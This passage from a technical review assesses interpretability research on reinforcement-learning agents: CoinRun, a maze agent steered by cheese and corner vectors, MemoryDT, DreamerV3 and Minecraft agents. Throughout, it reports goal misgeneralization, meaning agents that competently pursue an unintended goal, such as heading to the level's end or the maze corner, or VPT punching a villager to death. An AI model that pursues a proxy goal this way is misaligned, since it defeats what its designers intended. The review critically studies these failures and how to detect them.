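No later study appears to have tested the hypothesis directly. The closest is Filan's (2024) thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, which examined networks trained to predict CoinRun's reward from about 900,000 recorded steps of play. The networks predicted reward well on held-out steps, but linear probes could not recover the distance between the player and the coin with high accuracy. The networks also predicted high rewards for random pixels. Because they never chose an action, they are weak evidence about agents. Still, the results show that varied levels and good predictions don't guarantee that a network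 will represent the feature a person would expect. In the training levels, the coin was also always at the end.

### Moving the coin

Hilton and colleagues saw a related weakness in attribution. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Either way, its output would be much the same in ordinary levels.

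Moving the coin away from the end of the level tests which of the two an agent pursues. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place, next to the end wall, and tested them with the coin in a random reachable spot. The agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

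This is goal misgeneralization, the same kind of failure as heading north when the green door has moved. Getting stuck or falling into the lava would instead be a capability failure. Goal misgeneralization requires training that is varied enough to teach robust skills, and another goal that is correlated with the intended one during training but not later.

They also give a formal test, which compares two explanations of the agent's path τ. One averages the probability of that path over many goals an agent might be pursuing. The other averages it over fixed rules that map what is in front of the agent to a move, with no goal involved. Goal misgeneralization requires low reward and

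p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

They checked this on artificial paths in a 20×20 grid. The calculation gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to paths that led reliably to the goal's old location, and 6.7% to paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. It quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the diagnosis in CoinRun is based on watching the agent play.

An agent running to the right will hit some coins by accident, so a raw success rate is weak evidence that it represents the coin. In a replication, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference may come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

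The misdirected goal is easy to prevent. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the value estimate separately from the policy. Over 950 images, it was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference at any stage. When they made the end wall permeable, the value estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent walked through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. Attribution to the value estimate, as in the 2020 study, therefore shows what the critic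 uses, but the actor in CoinRun may be using something else.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) applies a behavioral test of intention to the same results. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would act differently were that outcome already guaranteed. The standard agent does not change course when the coin is placed directly in front of it, so by this test it does not intend to get the coin. An agent trained on varied coin positions does change course, which the test counts as intending to get the coin.

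### Does the network register the coin at all?

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, argue that their CoinRun agent does not represent the coin at all, rather than representing it and ignoring it. They tried to make an agent pursuing the wrong goal ask for help from another agent, which had been trained on randomly placed coins. When the agent asked for help based on uncertainty in its action probabilities, it mostly did so at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin. An anomaly detector that used the network's second-to-last layer did better, but its requests showed no correlation with the coin's appearance, and asking at random moments worked about as well as using the detector.

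To see how much better a request policy could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two directly on levels with moved coins. The policy that took the screen as input requested help in 11.4% of steps with the coin present and never when it was absent. The policy that took the agent's second-to-last layer as input requested help in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, and it tended to do so near ledges, where the coin often was. The researchers concluded that the agent's internal representations "do not capture the coin's existence".

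The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The evidence is the behavior of a policy trained for something else, not the results of a probe trained to detect the coin. That policy had little need for information about the coin because asking near ledges already worked so well. Even if the second-to-last layer contains no information about the coin, an earlier layer might contain some.

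The two findings come from different setups. Hilton and colleagues trained an unusually shallow network on the original CoinRun for 2 billion steps. They read its third convolutional layer in levels with the coin at the end. Trinh and colleagues used the slightly different Procgen version of the game and read a layer next to the output in levels with the coin moved. Langosco's agents were also trained on the Procgen version, for a tenth as many steps as Hilton's agent.

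The results don't strictly conflict. A network can detect a coin in its early layers, use that information slightly in estimating value, and discard it before choosing an action. It may also detect coins only when they are next to a wall, which would fit the yellow-brown shape that briefly raised the value estimate. The published 2020 network also runs past a coin that has been moved, so its coin feature was not evidence that it had the coin as a goal. However, that test used the Procgen levels, which lack the speed squares the network had trained with, so the coin's position was not the only change.

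The evidence rules out the natural interpretation of the 2020 pictures, that the agent sees the coin and heads for it. It is still unknown whether the network represents a coin in an unusual place. Training a linear probe at every layer on levels with the coin in many different places, and comparing the results with those from an untrained network, would largely settle this. Removing the coin feature in ordinary levels, as the researchers did for buzzsaws, would show whether the agent uses it.

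## How does a maze-solving agent represent its goal?

Researchers have edited a maze-solving agent's internal representation of its target, the cheese. This experiment has not yet been done for the coin in CoinRun.

The maze game belongs to Procgen, the collection that includes the newer version of CoinRun. The agent controls a mouse, which starts at the bottom left of a randomly generated maze and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. They lie on a 25×25 grid, with padding around the smaller ones. The network has no memory and receives the whole maze as a 64×64 color image at every step.

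Langosco and colleagues trained 15 of these agents with PPO in the same goal misgeneralization study as their CoinRun agents. During training, the cheese appeared only in a region at the top right of the maze. The size of this region varied by agent, from a single square to 15×15 squares. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies the agent trained with the 5×5 region. Its network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, this agent sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes goes to the top-right corner, and in some mazes reaches neither.

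### Cheese or corner

In many mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the mouse's route doesn't show which of the two it is pursuing. Mini and colleagues therefore concentrated on mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. They ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and discarded those with no decision square or with cheese in the training region, which left 5,239 runs. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be 71.4% accurate.

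They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of reaching the cheese from a weighted sum of maze features. Three distances alone raised the accuracy to 82.4%. For this agent, all three had negative weights, so the predicted chance of reaching the cheese fell as each distance increased. They also repeated the regression on 12 of the other agents.

| Distance | Accuracy without it | Agents with a negative weight |
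|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, in a straight line | 75.9% | 13 of 13 |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | 81.9% | 13 of 13 |
| Decision square to cheese, in a straight line | 81.7% | 9 of 13 |

Discounting explains why the number of steps matters, but not why the straight-line distance also matters. Mini and colleagues take the effect of straight-line distance as a sign that being visually close to the cheese triggers the agent to pursue it. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the two distances from the decision square are strongly correlated, leaving out the straight-line distance lowers prediction accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and its weight was zero or positive in four of the 13 agents.

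The distance from the cheese to the corner is by far the most useful predictor of whether the mouse goes to the cheese. Cheese attracts the mouse less the farther it is from where the cheese was during training, even when the walk is equally long. Training rewarded the agent only for responding to cheese near that corner, so this preference may come from the fully connected layers, where weights are specific to a location, but nobody has traced its origin.

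### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Most of the internal results concern one layer about halfway through the network, whose activations form 128 channels of 16×16 numbers. The project's first report, the blog post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), says that Peli Grietzer looked through the channels that changed when the cheese disappeared from the maze. In channel 55 he found positive numbers at the cheese's location and negative numbers elsewhere. When the cheese moved, the positive patch moved with it. Setting the channel to zero weakened the mouse's pursuit of cheese slightly but reliably, and had no other visible effect. The team then went through the layer by eye and picked out eleven channels that followed the cheese.

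To test whether these channels carry the cheese's location and little else, Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in all eleven with activations from another maze. If they do, the swap should make the mouse act as though its cheese had moved when the cheese locations differ, and have no effect when they match. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the locations differed and 11% when they matched.

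A second version of the test included a control with eleven randomly chosen channels and measured the average change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The location of the cheese mattered only when the cheese-tracking channels were replaced, as the hypothesis predicts. However, replacing them had more effect than replacing random channels even when the cheese was in the same place, so they must also carry something else that affects behavior. Mini and colleagues admit that these results are weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate. The averages are small partly because at most squares the agent has no real choice between cheese and corner, so the decision-square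 test is more informative. But the random-channel control was run only for the less informative test.

### Moving the goal with one number

If channel 55 marks the cheese's location, then activating it at a different position should redirect the mouse. Mini and colleagues tested this by setting a single activation in the channel to +5.5 and running the rest of the network as usual. The mouse often headed for the corresponding part of the maze, in some cases ignoring the real cheese. In other mazes it ignored the edit, as it sometimes ignores cheese.

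To measure the effect, they removed the cheese from 100 mazes and targeted each open square in turn. Their score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct route. For example, a route of three moves with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 scores 0.6, the cube root of their product (0.216). Taking the root keeps long routes from scoring low merely because they are long.

In 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when the researchers edited only channel 55, and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels, setting one activation in each to +1.0. These scores are not success rates. The mouse would follow a ten-move route with a score of 0.695 without a pause or a wrong turn only 2.6% of the time, and one with a score of 0.647 only 1.3% of the time. It reaches the end of the route more often than that because it can also arrive after a detour.

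Control scores fell as the target got farther from the path between the start and the top-right corner. The edit does not account for all of this decline, because the unedited agent also seldom visits those squares. At every distance, the edited agent was more likely than the unedited one to reach the target. Scores also fell in larger mazes, although the team had thought from individual examples that smaller mazes were harder to control.

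Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network must have other cheese-tracking circuits that they did not find. That is plausible, but some of the gap may arise because the edit changes only one number per channel, whereas real cheese produces a whole pattern of activations in each channel.

### Subtracting the cheese

The team's other method does not require knowing what a channel represents. They ran the network twice on the same maze with the mouse at the start, once with the cheese and once without it. The difference between the two sets of activations is the cheese vector.

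The blog post illustrates this with an imaginary layer that has only two activations. They are (1, 3) with the cheese and (0, 2) without it, so the cheese vector is

(1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1)

Suppose the mouse then walks to another square, where the activations are (4, 2). Subtracting the vector leaves (3, 1), which the later layers take as input. At the starting square, the subtraction just restores the activations of a maze without cheese, so its success there would prove nothing. At other squares the activations are different, and the same vector might not have worked.

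In 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's behavior somewhat incoherent, so the effect of subtracting the vector does not come from general damage. Adding the cheese vector did not strengthen the mouse's pursuit of cheese.

Grietzer suggested that the vector affects whether the network registers cheese at a particular place. If the network already registers the cheese, a stronger signal may change nothing. This would also explain why a vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of where it was in the first maze. In some mazes, subtracting the vector had exactly the same effect on behavior as hiding the cheese, but in at least one it did not, so this explanation is incomplete.

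Turner (2023), in *Maze-solving agents*, built a second vector for the top-right corner. He opened a path in the maze to a higher square at the top right, then subtracted the original maze's activations from those of the altered maze. Adding this top-right vector drew the mouse to the corner, including in a maze where it normally stopped at a dead end just below. Subtracting it had almost no effect. The effect of adding the vector did not grow in proportion to its size. In one maze, half the vector had a minor effect, the full vector had a strong one, five times the vector had little additional effect, and 20 times the vector sent the mouse down and left.

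Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector combined their effects, so the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. The evidence is a set of example mazes rather than a measured success rate.

Turner interprets the top-right vector as raising the priority of going to the corner. But the two mazes used to compute it differ in their walls, so the vector may instead signal to the later layers that a path is open near the corner. One of his examples fits this second reading. A vector taken from a small maze, whose corner lies nearer the middle of the grid, drew the mouse towards the middle of a larger maze.

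Turner also computed cheese vectors for the other agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. He had given 80% odds that the method would work on at least 7 of the 14. From maps of the mouse's preferred moves, he judged that it worked on all the agents that go out of their way for cheese, although the 2×2 agent was ambiguous because it rarely does. This is one of the few results on trained agents that approaches the fourth grade of evidence, because Turner made his prediction before testing the new networks.

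### Is this a representation of a goal?

Mini and colleagues describe the network's goal representations as redundant, distributed and retargetable. The evidence is strongest for "retargetable", if the word means that editing the representations can change where the mouse is likely to go. The edits work best near the route the mouse already favors, and the researchers tuned the strength of the edits to maximize their effect.

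It is reasonable to infer that the channels are "redundant", because removing channel 55 had a weak effect and editing all eleven channels had a larger one. However, the team chose those channels by eye, and they may not all have the same function. The blog post reports that editing channel 88 had a similar effect to editing channel 55, while editing channel 42 affected only certain parts of the maze. A stricter test would be to set all eleven channels to zero and compare the result with the effect of hiding the cheese.

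The channels also may not represent a goal at all. They could simply record where the cheese is, in which case editing channel 55 makes the network represent cheese where there is none. Whatever makes the mouse go to cheese would then lie in later layers, which turn a location into moves. The experiments on the eleven channels do not distinguish between these possibilities, because the mouse would head for the location marked in the channels either way.

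The work therefore provides good evidence of the second grade. It does not identify which weights detect the cheese and write its location into the channels, or which weights use that location to compute a path through the maze.

### From a location to a direction

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a student project from the ARENA training program, examined the last convolutional layer of the same network. It compared two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the path to the cheese led up in one and right in the other. Several channels responded very differently to the two mazes. Channel 121 had high activations when the path led up, and channel 73 did when it led right.

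These channels signaled a move, whether or not it led to the cheese. The project looked at decision squares where channel 73 was strongly active. When the cheese was in its training region, the mouse went right in 98% of cases, and right was the way to the cheese in 98%. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went right in 98% of cases, but right was the way to the cheese in only 33%. In most of the remaining cases, right was the way to the corner.

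By the last convolutional layer, the network has largely selected a direction, so the choice between cheese and corner happens in earlier layers. Seven convolutional layers lie between this layer and the one with the cheese-tracking channels, and nobody has worked out what those seven layers compute.

The project also set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. This confirms that the channel pushes the mouse upward. The result is weaker evidence that the channel causes the misgeneralization, because almost any edit that discourages going up should help when the cheese is at the bottom. Zeroing 16 important channels at once in one maze changed the policy considerably, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese, so no small set of channels seems to control the decision.

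Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied an agent from the same family using saliency maps and plots of its activations. In a maze without cheese, it moved up with a probability of more than 80%. To test whether it preferred going up or reaching the corner, they built a maze where it could go up or take a leftward path that brought it closer to the corner, and it went left with a probability of 96%. When they placed the agent in the corner and the cheese at the bottom left, it had less than a 10% chance of setting off towards the cheese, which counts against the idea that it goes to the corner as a step towards reaching the cheese.

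These handmade mazes support the behavioral account, but there are only a few of them. Trim and Grayston did not edit the cheese-tracking channels. They tried to sort the activations at that layer into meaningful groups, but the results were inconclusive. Their plots of the first layer show that inspecting channels one at a time can easily miss something. No single channel stood out at the mouse or the cheese, but grouping locations by their values across all 64 channels revealed classes for both.

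### A network built to be read

Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, trained a new maze agent with a design that makes its weights easier to analyze. An ordinary convolutional layer computes a weighted sum and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function. Their bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of the same input patch *x* and multiplies them:

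output = (u·x)(v·x)

Algebra can always rewrite such a product as a sum of squares:

output = Σ λᵢ (fᵢ·x)²

Each *fᵢ*, called an eigenfilter, is a pattern that the layer responds to, and the sign of λᵢ determines whether the pattern raises or lowers the output. For example, if the two sums are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, their product is x₁² − x₂², so the first input raises the output and the second lowers it. Researchers can find the eigenfilters and their signs from the weights without running the agent.

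To connect these patterns to the cheese, Oozeer and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect cheese at one particular square, using 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 with no cheese. They split the probe into directions among the channels and looked for the eigenfilters in the preceding layer that write to the most important direction. The strongest positive eigenfilter responded most at the cheese but also to other things, which the strongest negative one suppressed, so together they formed a cheese detector.

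This analysis comes closer than the earlier work to identifying the weights that compute the cheese's location, but it covers only one direction of one probe at one square. The top direction accounts for 30% of the variance in the probe's weights, and it takes 16 directions to account for 90%. The probe's accuracy is weak evidence that the network computes the cheese's location, because the probe was already nearly perfect on the first layer's output, where the cheese is still a patch of unusual color.

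The ablations do not show that the agent uses this detector. Oozeer and colleagues removed eigenfilters from each output channel and measured how well the agent solved 20 mazes. Keeping two per channel restored full performance, but this was guaranteed, because a product of two weighted sums has at most two eigenfilters with a nonzero λ. When they removed the whole last convolutional layer, the agent still solved the mazes, but more slowly. Their network also differs from the one Mini and colleagues studied, so these results neither confirm nor contradict the role of the eleven channels.

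### Several targets, shared channels

Agents may develop dedicated channels because they have only one target. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, examined an agent trained on Heist, a Procgen maze game in which the player collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order and then a gem. The author placed each of the four objects at the end of the same corridor. The same channels responded to all four, but at different average levels.

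In a maze with no locks, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key first 94% of the time. Strongly negative activations may mark the regions the agent has yet to visit and fade as it collects the objects there, so raising all the activations would imitate a later stage of the game. Setting activations to zero over three arms of a cross-shaped maze sent the agent into the fourth arm every time, whichever object was there.

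The experiment with zeros is more convincing because zero is within the channels' normal range. But most of the results come from one snapshot of one small network. They suggest that the eleven cheese channels are one way to encode a target, and that an agent with several targets may not have a separate set of channels for each.

### Where the competing goals come from

The ARENA project's self-described "wild guess" is that the mouse has two goals because it first learned to go to the corner, then started to learn about the cheese, and finished training before the old goal had disappeared. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, provide evidence that goals can persist this way. They trained agents in 8×8 mazes to reach an object of a given shape and color, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them again on another object.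 They then gave each agent a choice between two objects, in 276 combinations, and recorded which one it reached first.

Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. In 89.7% of the pairs not used to fit them, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. Shape generally mattered more than color. Agents also continued to value features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them.

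Brown and Young modeled these preferences with ten numbers per agent, representing the values of individual colors and shapes. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the features of the current goal equally until the object reaches a fixed target. If the target is 4 and all values start at 0, training on a red cross gives red and cross values of 2 each. If the next goal is a red plus, it already has a value of 2 from being red, so training raises red to 3 and plus to only 1, while cross stays at 2. An agent trained only on the red plus would have given plus a value of 2, so the earlier training on the red cross reduced how much the agent learned about the new shape.

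The full model also lets some features gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another. Brown and Young fitted it to agents trained in one stage and could then predict the preferences of agents trained in two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

These results make the guess about the corner more plausible but don't test it. A direct test would be to save copies of the cheese agent throughout training and check whether it heads for the corner before it learns to respond to cheese. Brown and Young trained each agent from a single random start. They studied only the agents' choices, so it is unknown whether the networks contain anything that corresponds to the ten numbers.

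Changing the training mazes can make an agent less likely to pursue the wrong goal, without any knowledge of the network's internals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) uses mazes where the cheese is usually in a corner. Its methods favor training mazes in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. An agent that always runs to the corner does badly when the cheese is elsewhere, so it trains on more of those mazes. Agents trained this way pursued the wrong goal less often than agents trained on a fixed mixture of mazes, although some still did. Comparing the cheese-tracking channels of the two kinds of agent would show whether the training changes how the network represents distant cheese or only how the agent acts on that information.

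## What do memory and transformer agents in gridworlds and Minecraft compute?

The maze agent sees its whole maze at every step, so it doesn't need memory. An agent that sees only part of its world has to store what it has seen, and an explanation of such an agent should identify what it stores and how that information affects later decisions. Researchers have studied this in small gridworld transformers, a recurrent agent that learns a model of its world, and a Minecraft agent whose memory covers about six seconds of play.

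### Asking a network for a score

A decision transformer learns from recorded episodes to predict the next action. At each time step it receives the current state, the action taken, and the reward-to-go, which is the reward still to come in that episode. The reward-to-go comes from the recording during training. During play the researcher chooses it, setting it high to request the moves of an agent that does well or low to request those of an agent that fails.

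Like Othello-GPT, a decision transformer learns only to imitate recorded play. In the studies below, an agent trained by reinforcement learning produced those recordings, so the findings are indirect evidence about such agents.

Joseph Bloom's first example, from 2023, has one layer with two attention heads and an MLP. It receives only the current state and the reward-to-go, so it has no memory. Its task, from the MiniGrid collection of gridworlds, is to reach a green goal square while obstacles move randomly. Hitting a wall or an obstacle ends the episode with a reward of −1. The agent went to the goal when Bloom requested a reward of 0.9, but when he requested −1, it stayed away from the goal and stopped avoiding obstacles.

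To see which parts of the network were responsible, he split the difference between two logits into contributions from each component:

logit(forward) − logit(right) = Σ (component's output) · (w_forward − w_right)

Here *w* stands for each action's output weights. The sum is exact because Bloom removed the normalization steps that transformers usually contain.

One contribution comes directly from the square ahead of the agent. MiniGrid gives every object and color a numeric code, and the network multiplies the object code by 0.27 and the color code by −0.742.

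| Square ahead | Object code | Color code | Push towards forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

This component strongly discourages walking into walls and mildly encourages entering the goal, but it does nothing to avoid obstacles, which these codes represent as three-quarters of a goal.

The second attention head handles obstacles. When the square ahead is empty, it attends more to the reward-to-go, which pushes the agent forward. When the square is occupied, it attends more to the state, where high object codes push against going forward. Bloom replaced this head's output with its average, and the agent walked into obstacles even when he requested a reward-to-go of 0.9. Doing the same to the first head made the agent enter the goal from above when he had requested −1. Ablating the MLP made it enter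 from the left.

This is partly third-grade evidence, since it traces a behavior from input codes through specific weights to an action. But the evidence comes from a few example situations in one network, and Bloom had adjusted the training to make that network easy to interpret. He presented the work as a proof of concept.

### Remembering a key or a ball

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a Gridworld Agent* (Bloom, 2023) introduced a larger model, MemoryDT, whose task does need memory. The agent starts next to a key or a ball, walks down a corridor, and finds a key on one side and a ball on the other. It earns a reward for going to the object that matches the first one, which is now out of sight. MemoryDT has three layers with eight attention heads each and receives the last nine time steps. Bloom trained it on 24,000 episodes recorded from a recurrent PPO agent, and made that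 agent's choices more random in two-thirds of them so that the recordings included mistakes and recoveries.

MemoryDT goes to the matching object when conditioned on a high reward and to the other one when conditioned on zero reward, with one exception. When the first object is a key and the two objects to choose between are in one particular arrangement, the model does not clearly favor either one when conditioned on a high reward. If it then takes its most probable actions, it turns around, views the key again, and goes to the matching object. When conditioned on zero reward in the same situation, it turns towards the wrong object 88% of the time, so the information about the key seems to have been available all along. Activation patching showed that this information moves directly from the first frame to the position where the model chooses its action, but Bloom had not yet worked out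 the circuits involved.

*Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (Bloom and Bailey, 2023) focuses on how the model represents the first object. MemoryDT encodes each observation as a sum of learned vectors, one for each item in view, such as "key at this square". Bloom and Bailey took the vectors for keys and balls at squares where the agent might see the first object, and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which those vectors vary most. The main direction separated keys from balls regardless of the square, and they named it the instruction feature.

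If the model identifies the first object from this direction, adding misleading vectors should change its choice between left and right. When the first object was a key, they left it in place and added the vectors for balls at two other squares as decoys. They scored the resulting change in the logit difference between left and right as a share of the change from actually replacing the key with a ball. For example, if the logit difference is 4 in the original, −4 after the real swap and −2.8 with the decoys, the score is 6.8/8 = 0.85.

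Most scores for two decoys were between 0.80 and 0.90, and the best was 0.92. A single decoy should have had about half the effect of two, and in many cases it did, but in others it had almost none. In one scenario, the same decoy scored 0.43 at one square and 0.03 at the other.

The decoys alone are weak evidence about the instruction feature, because a ball in a place where the first object can appear might change the model's output in several ways. Bloom and Bailey therefore also changed the strength of the instruction feature directly, without changing the rest of the observation. The logit difference responded much as it had to the decoys, which is good second-grade evidence that the decoys work through this direction. The decoys also worked on a second model with a different kind of MLP. This is a small step towards the fourth grade, but both models were trained on the same recordings,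 and nobody outside the project appears to have repeated the result.

An ideal player would always change its choice when the first object changes. MemoryDT did not in one arrangement of the targets, and Bloom and Bailey could not explain why. They also did not determine how the attention heads combine the instruction feature with the targets, or how the reward-to-go reverses the choice.

### Remembering a rejected move

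A transformer in the Game of Hidden Rules sorts nine shapes into four buckets under one of two rules, which disagree about every shape. It isn't told which rule applies. In the rollouts shown in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, the agent starts with a move that fits one rule and switches to the other rule if the game rejects that move. Its weights are fixed during play, so the switch must come from its record of earlier moves. The agent first learned to imitate a scripted player and then, unlike MemoryDT, was fine-tuned on reward with an actor-critic method.

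The sparse autoencoder found features that match the chosen shape or bucket. Among features that were each at least 80% precise, at least one was active in an average of 78.5% of the decisions involving a given shape, and in all of the decisions involving a given bucket. But the bucket features, taken together, were right only 51.3% of the time they were active, which makes their full coverage less impressive. A group can be less precise than each of its features because the features can be wrong on different decisions. For example, if four features are active on the same 40 correct decisions, and each is also active on 10 wrong ones that the others aren't, each feature is 80% precise but the group is only 50% precise.

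The bucket is also the agent's own output, and the autoencoder was trained partly to reconstruct the agent's action scores, so bucket features were likely to appear regardless of what the agent remembers. One feature is active when the agent's first move is to put a circle in bucket 1, which is correct about half the time. This feature could represent a guess about the rule or just the move. The study did not change any features to find out, so its evidence stays at the first grade. A much better test would be to remove a feature just after a rejected move and see whether the agent still switches.

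### A small network inside DreamerV3

DreamerV3 learns a recurrent model of its world and trains its policy on sequences that the model imagines. Sobotka (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, a workshop paper, looked for the weights that let the agent store information and act on it later. The search used a differentiable method to extract circuits. Methods of this kind usually give every weight a mask value between 0 and 1 and use gradient descent to minimize something like

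loss with the masked weights + λ × (sum of the mask values)

The first term keeps the agent performing well, and the second drives as many masks as possible to zero. At the end, each mask is rounded, so every weight is either kept or removed.

Sobotka found subnetworks that kept full task performance with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters. These circuits appeared early in training, and applying them as masks to undertrained agents improved those agents' performance. Sobotka also used the circuits to choose which weights to edit, and the edits changed the agent's behavior as intended 90% of the time on average.

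Finding a subnetwork that can do the task doesn't explain how the agent does it. In a network of 10 million parameters, 0.16% would still be 16,000 parameters, and someone would have to work out what they compute. The full network may also contain several subnetworks that could each do the task. If so, finding one of them gives little evidence about which the agent relies on.

A deeper problem is that choosing which weights to keep is a kind of training. The mask improved undertrained agents, so it changed what they compute. Removing the small circuit from the full network would test whether the agent's memory depends on it. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how much of the performance comes from the mask.

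The edits are second-grade evidence that these weights can control behavior. How strongly they support the circuit depends on how often the same editing method succeeds with an equally large random set of weights. No one seems to have repeated the extraction. The closest work is Zhang's *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, which probed two other world models trained on Breakout and Pong. Linear probes could read object positions and scores from both models, and more flexible probes did only slightly better.

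### Six seconds of memory in Minecraft

Video PreTraining (VPT) is a Minecraft agent with 250 million parameters. It learned to imitate 70,000 hours of human play, then trained with reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe. This takes many steps, from chopping trees to smelting iron, and the agent succeeds in about 2% of episodes. A successful run lasts three to ten minutes, but VPT's transformer receives only the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds.

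It is unclear how the agent keeps track of its progress through the task. The items on screen partly indicate its stage, since an agent holding a stone pickaxe and no iron one should look for iron. But *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos et al., 2024) reports that VPT copes well when its items are in unusual slots, even ones it can see only by opening the inventory. Plots of all 64 attention heads show that the agent always attends to the last three or four frames, and also to a few earlier ones. Some of these earlier frames show a block breaking or the message that appears when the agent makes a stone pickaxe. They may help the agent track which stage it has reached, though Jucys and colleagues call this speculative. Attention maps show which frames a head attends to, but not what information it takes from them or whether the agent uses that information.

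One attention head attends to the previous frame whenever the inventory is open, and another attends to the current frame when the agent looks up. An earlier circuit analysis, *Mining the Diamond Miner* (2023), found a head that encodes the attack action, which the agent uses to chop and mine. Ablating that head barely changed the agent's performance.

Other heads may take over when this one is missing. The agent may also be too confident for the ablation to matter, since Jucys and colleagues found that ablating a single head's output changes VPT's actions only when the agent is uncertain. With a tree straight ahead, the probability of attacking is often above 99.99%, so even a large drop in log-odds would barely change what the agent does. Removing a head that contributes to a decision can therefore leave the agent's success rate unchanged. The two studies are consistent, but neither establishes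 what the attack head does, so the evidence for it stays at the first grade.

VPT's randomness also makes behavioral tests slow. In one trial, Jucys and colleagues gave the agent enough logs at the start to make a crafting table. It opened its inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them and went to chop trees. The researchers needed more than 500 further episodes to see this again, and in most of those episodes the agent used the logs.

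Jucys and colleagues' most striking result also comes from a behavioral test, in which they fixed a villager in brown clothes in place with invisible blocks and put leaves and logs above it. In roughly 30% of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches. They describe this as goal misgeneralization, but they also say that VPT mistakes the villager for a tree trunk. If so, VPT may have the right goal but misidentify an object, much as the CoinRun agent briefly registered a background shape as a coin. The CoinRun agents that ran past a moved coin are a clearer case of goal misgeneralization, since they went competently to the wrong place.

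### Finding trees in Minetest

The research group EleutherAI used PPO to train a much smaller agent to break wood in Minetest, an open-source engine for Minecraft-like games. The agent is a network with three convolutional layers that takes small grayscale images as input. To make the task learnable, the group kept the dig button permanently pressed and gave extra reward for things like being near a tree.

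They began by generating images that would make the agent turn left or right. The images were hard to interpret, but they suggested that the agent turns towards whichever side of the screen has a rougher texture, such as that of a tree. Screenshots from the game partly supported this. A tree on the right made the agent favor turning right, and mirroring the image reversed the preference. The agent turned towards trees both by day, when they are darker than the sky, and at night, when they are brighter than their surroundings, so it was not simply turning towards the darker side.

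The group found one neuron in the second layer and one in the third that responded fairly consistently to trees. The gradient of the turning preference with respect to the third-layer neuron was strong and had the expected sign, but the group did not change the neuron, so this evidence falls somewhat short of the second grade. Many second-layer neurons had no clear meaning. Detecting trees also doesn't explain steering, because later weights must still convert a tree's location into a left or right turn. EleutherAI reported that they had not fully understood the network, and there seems to be no later analysis of this policy.

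### Training a network to be readable

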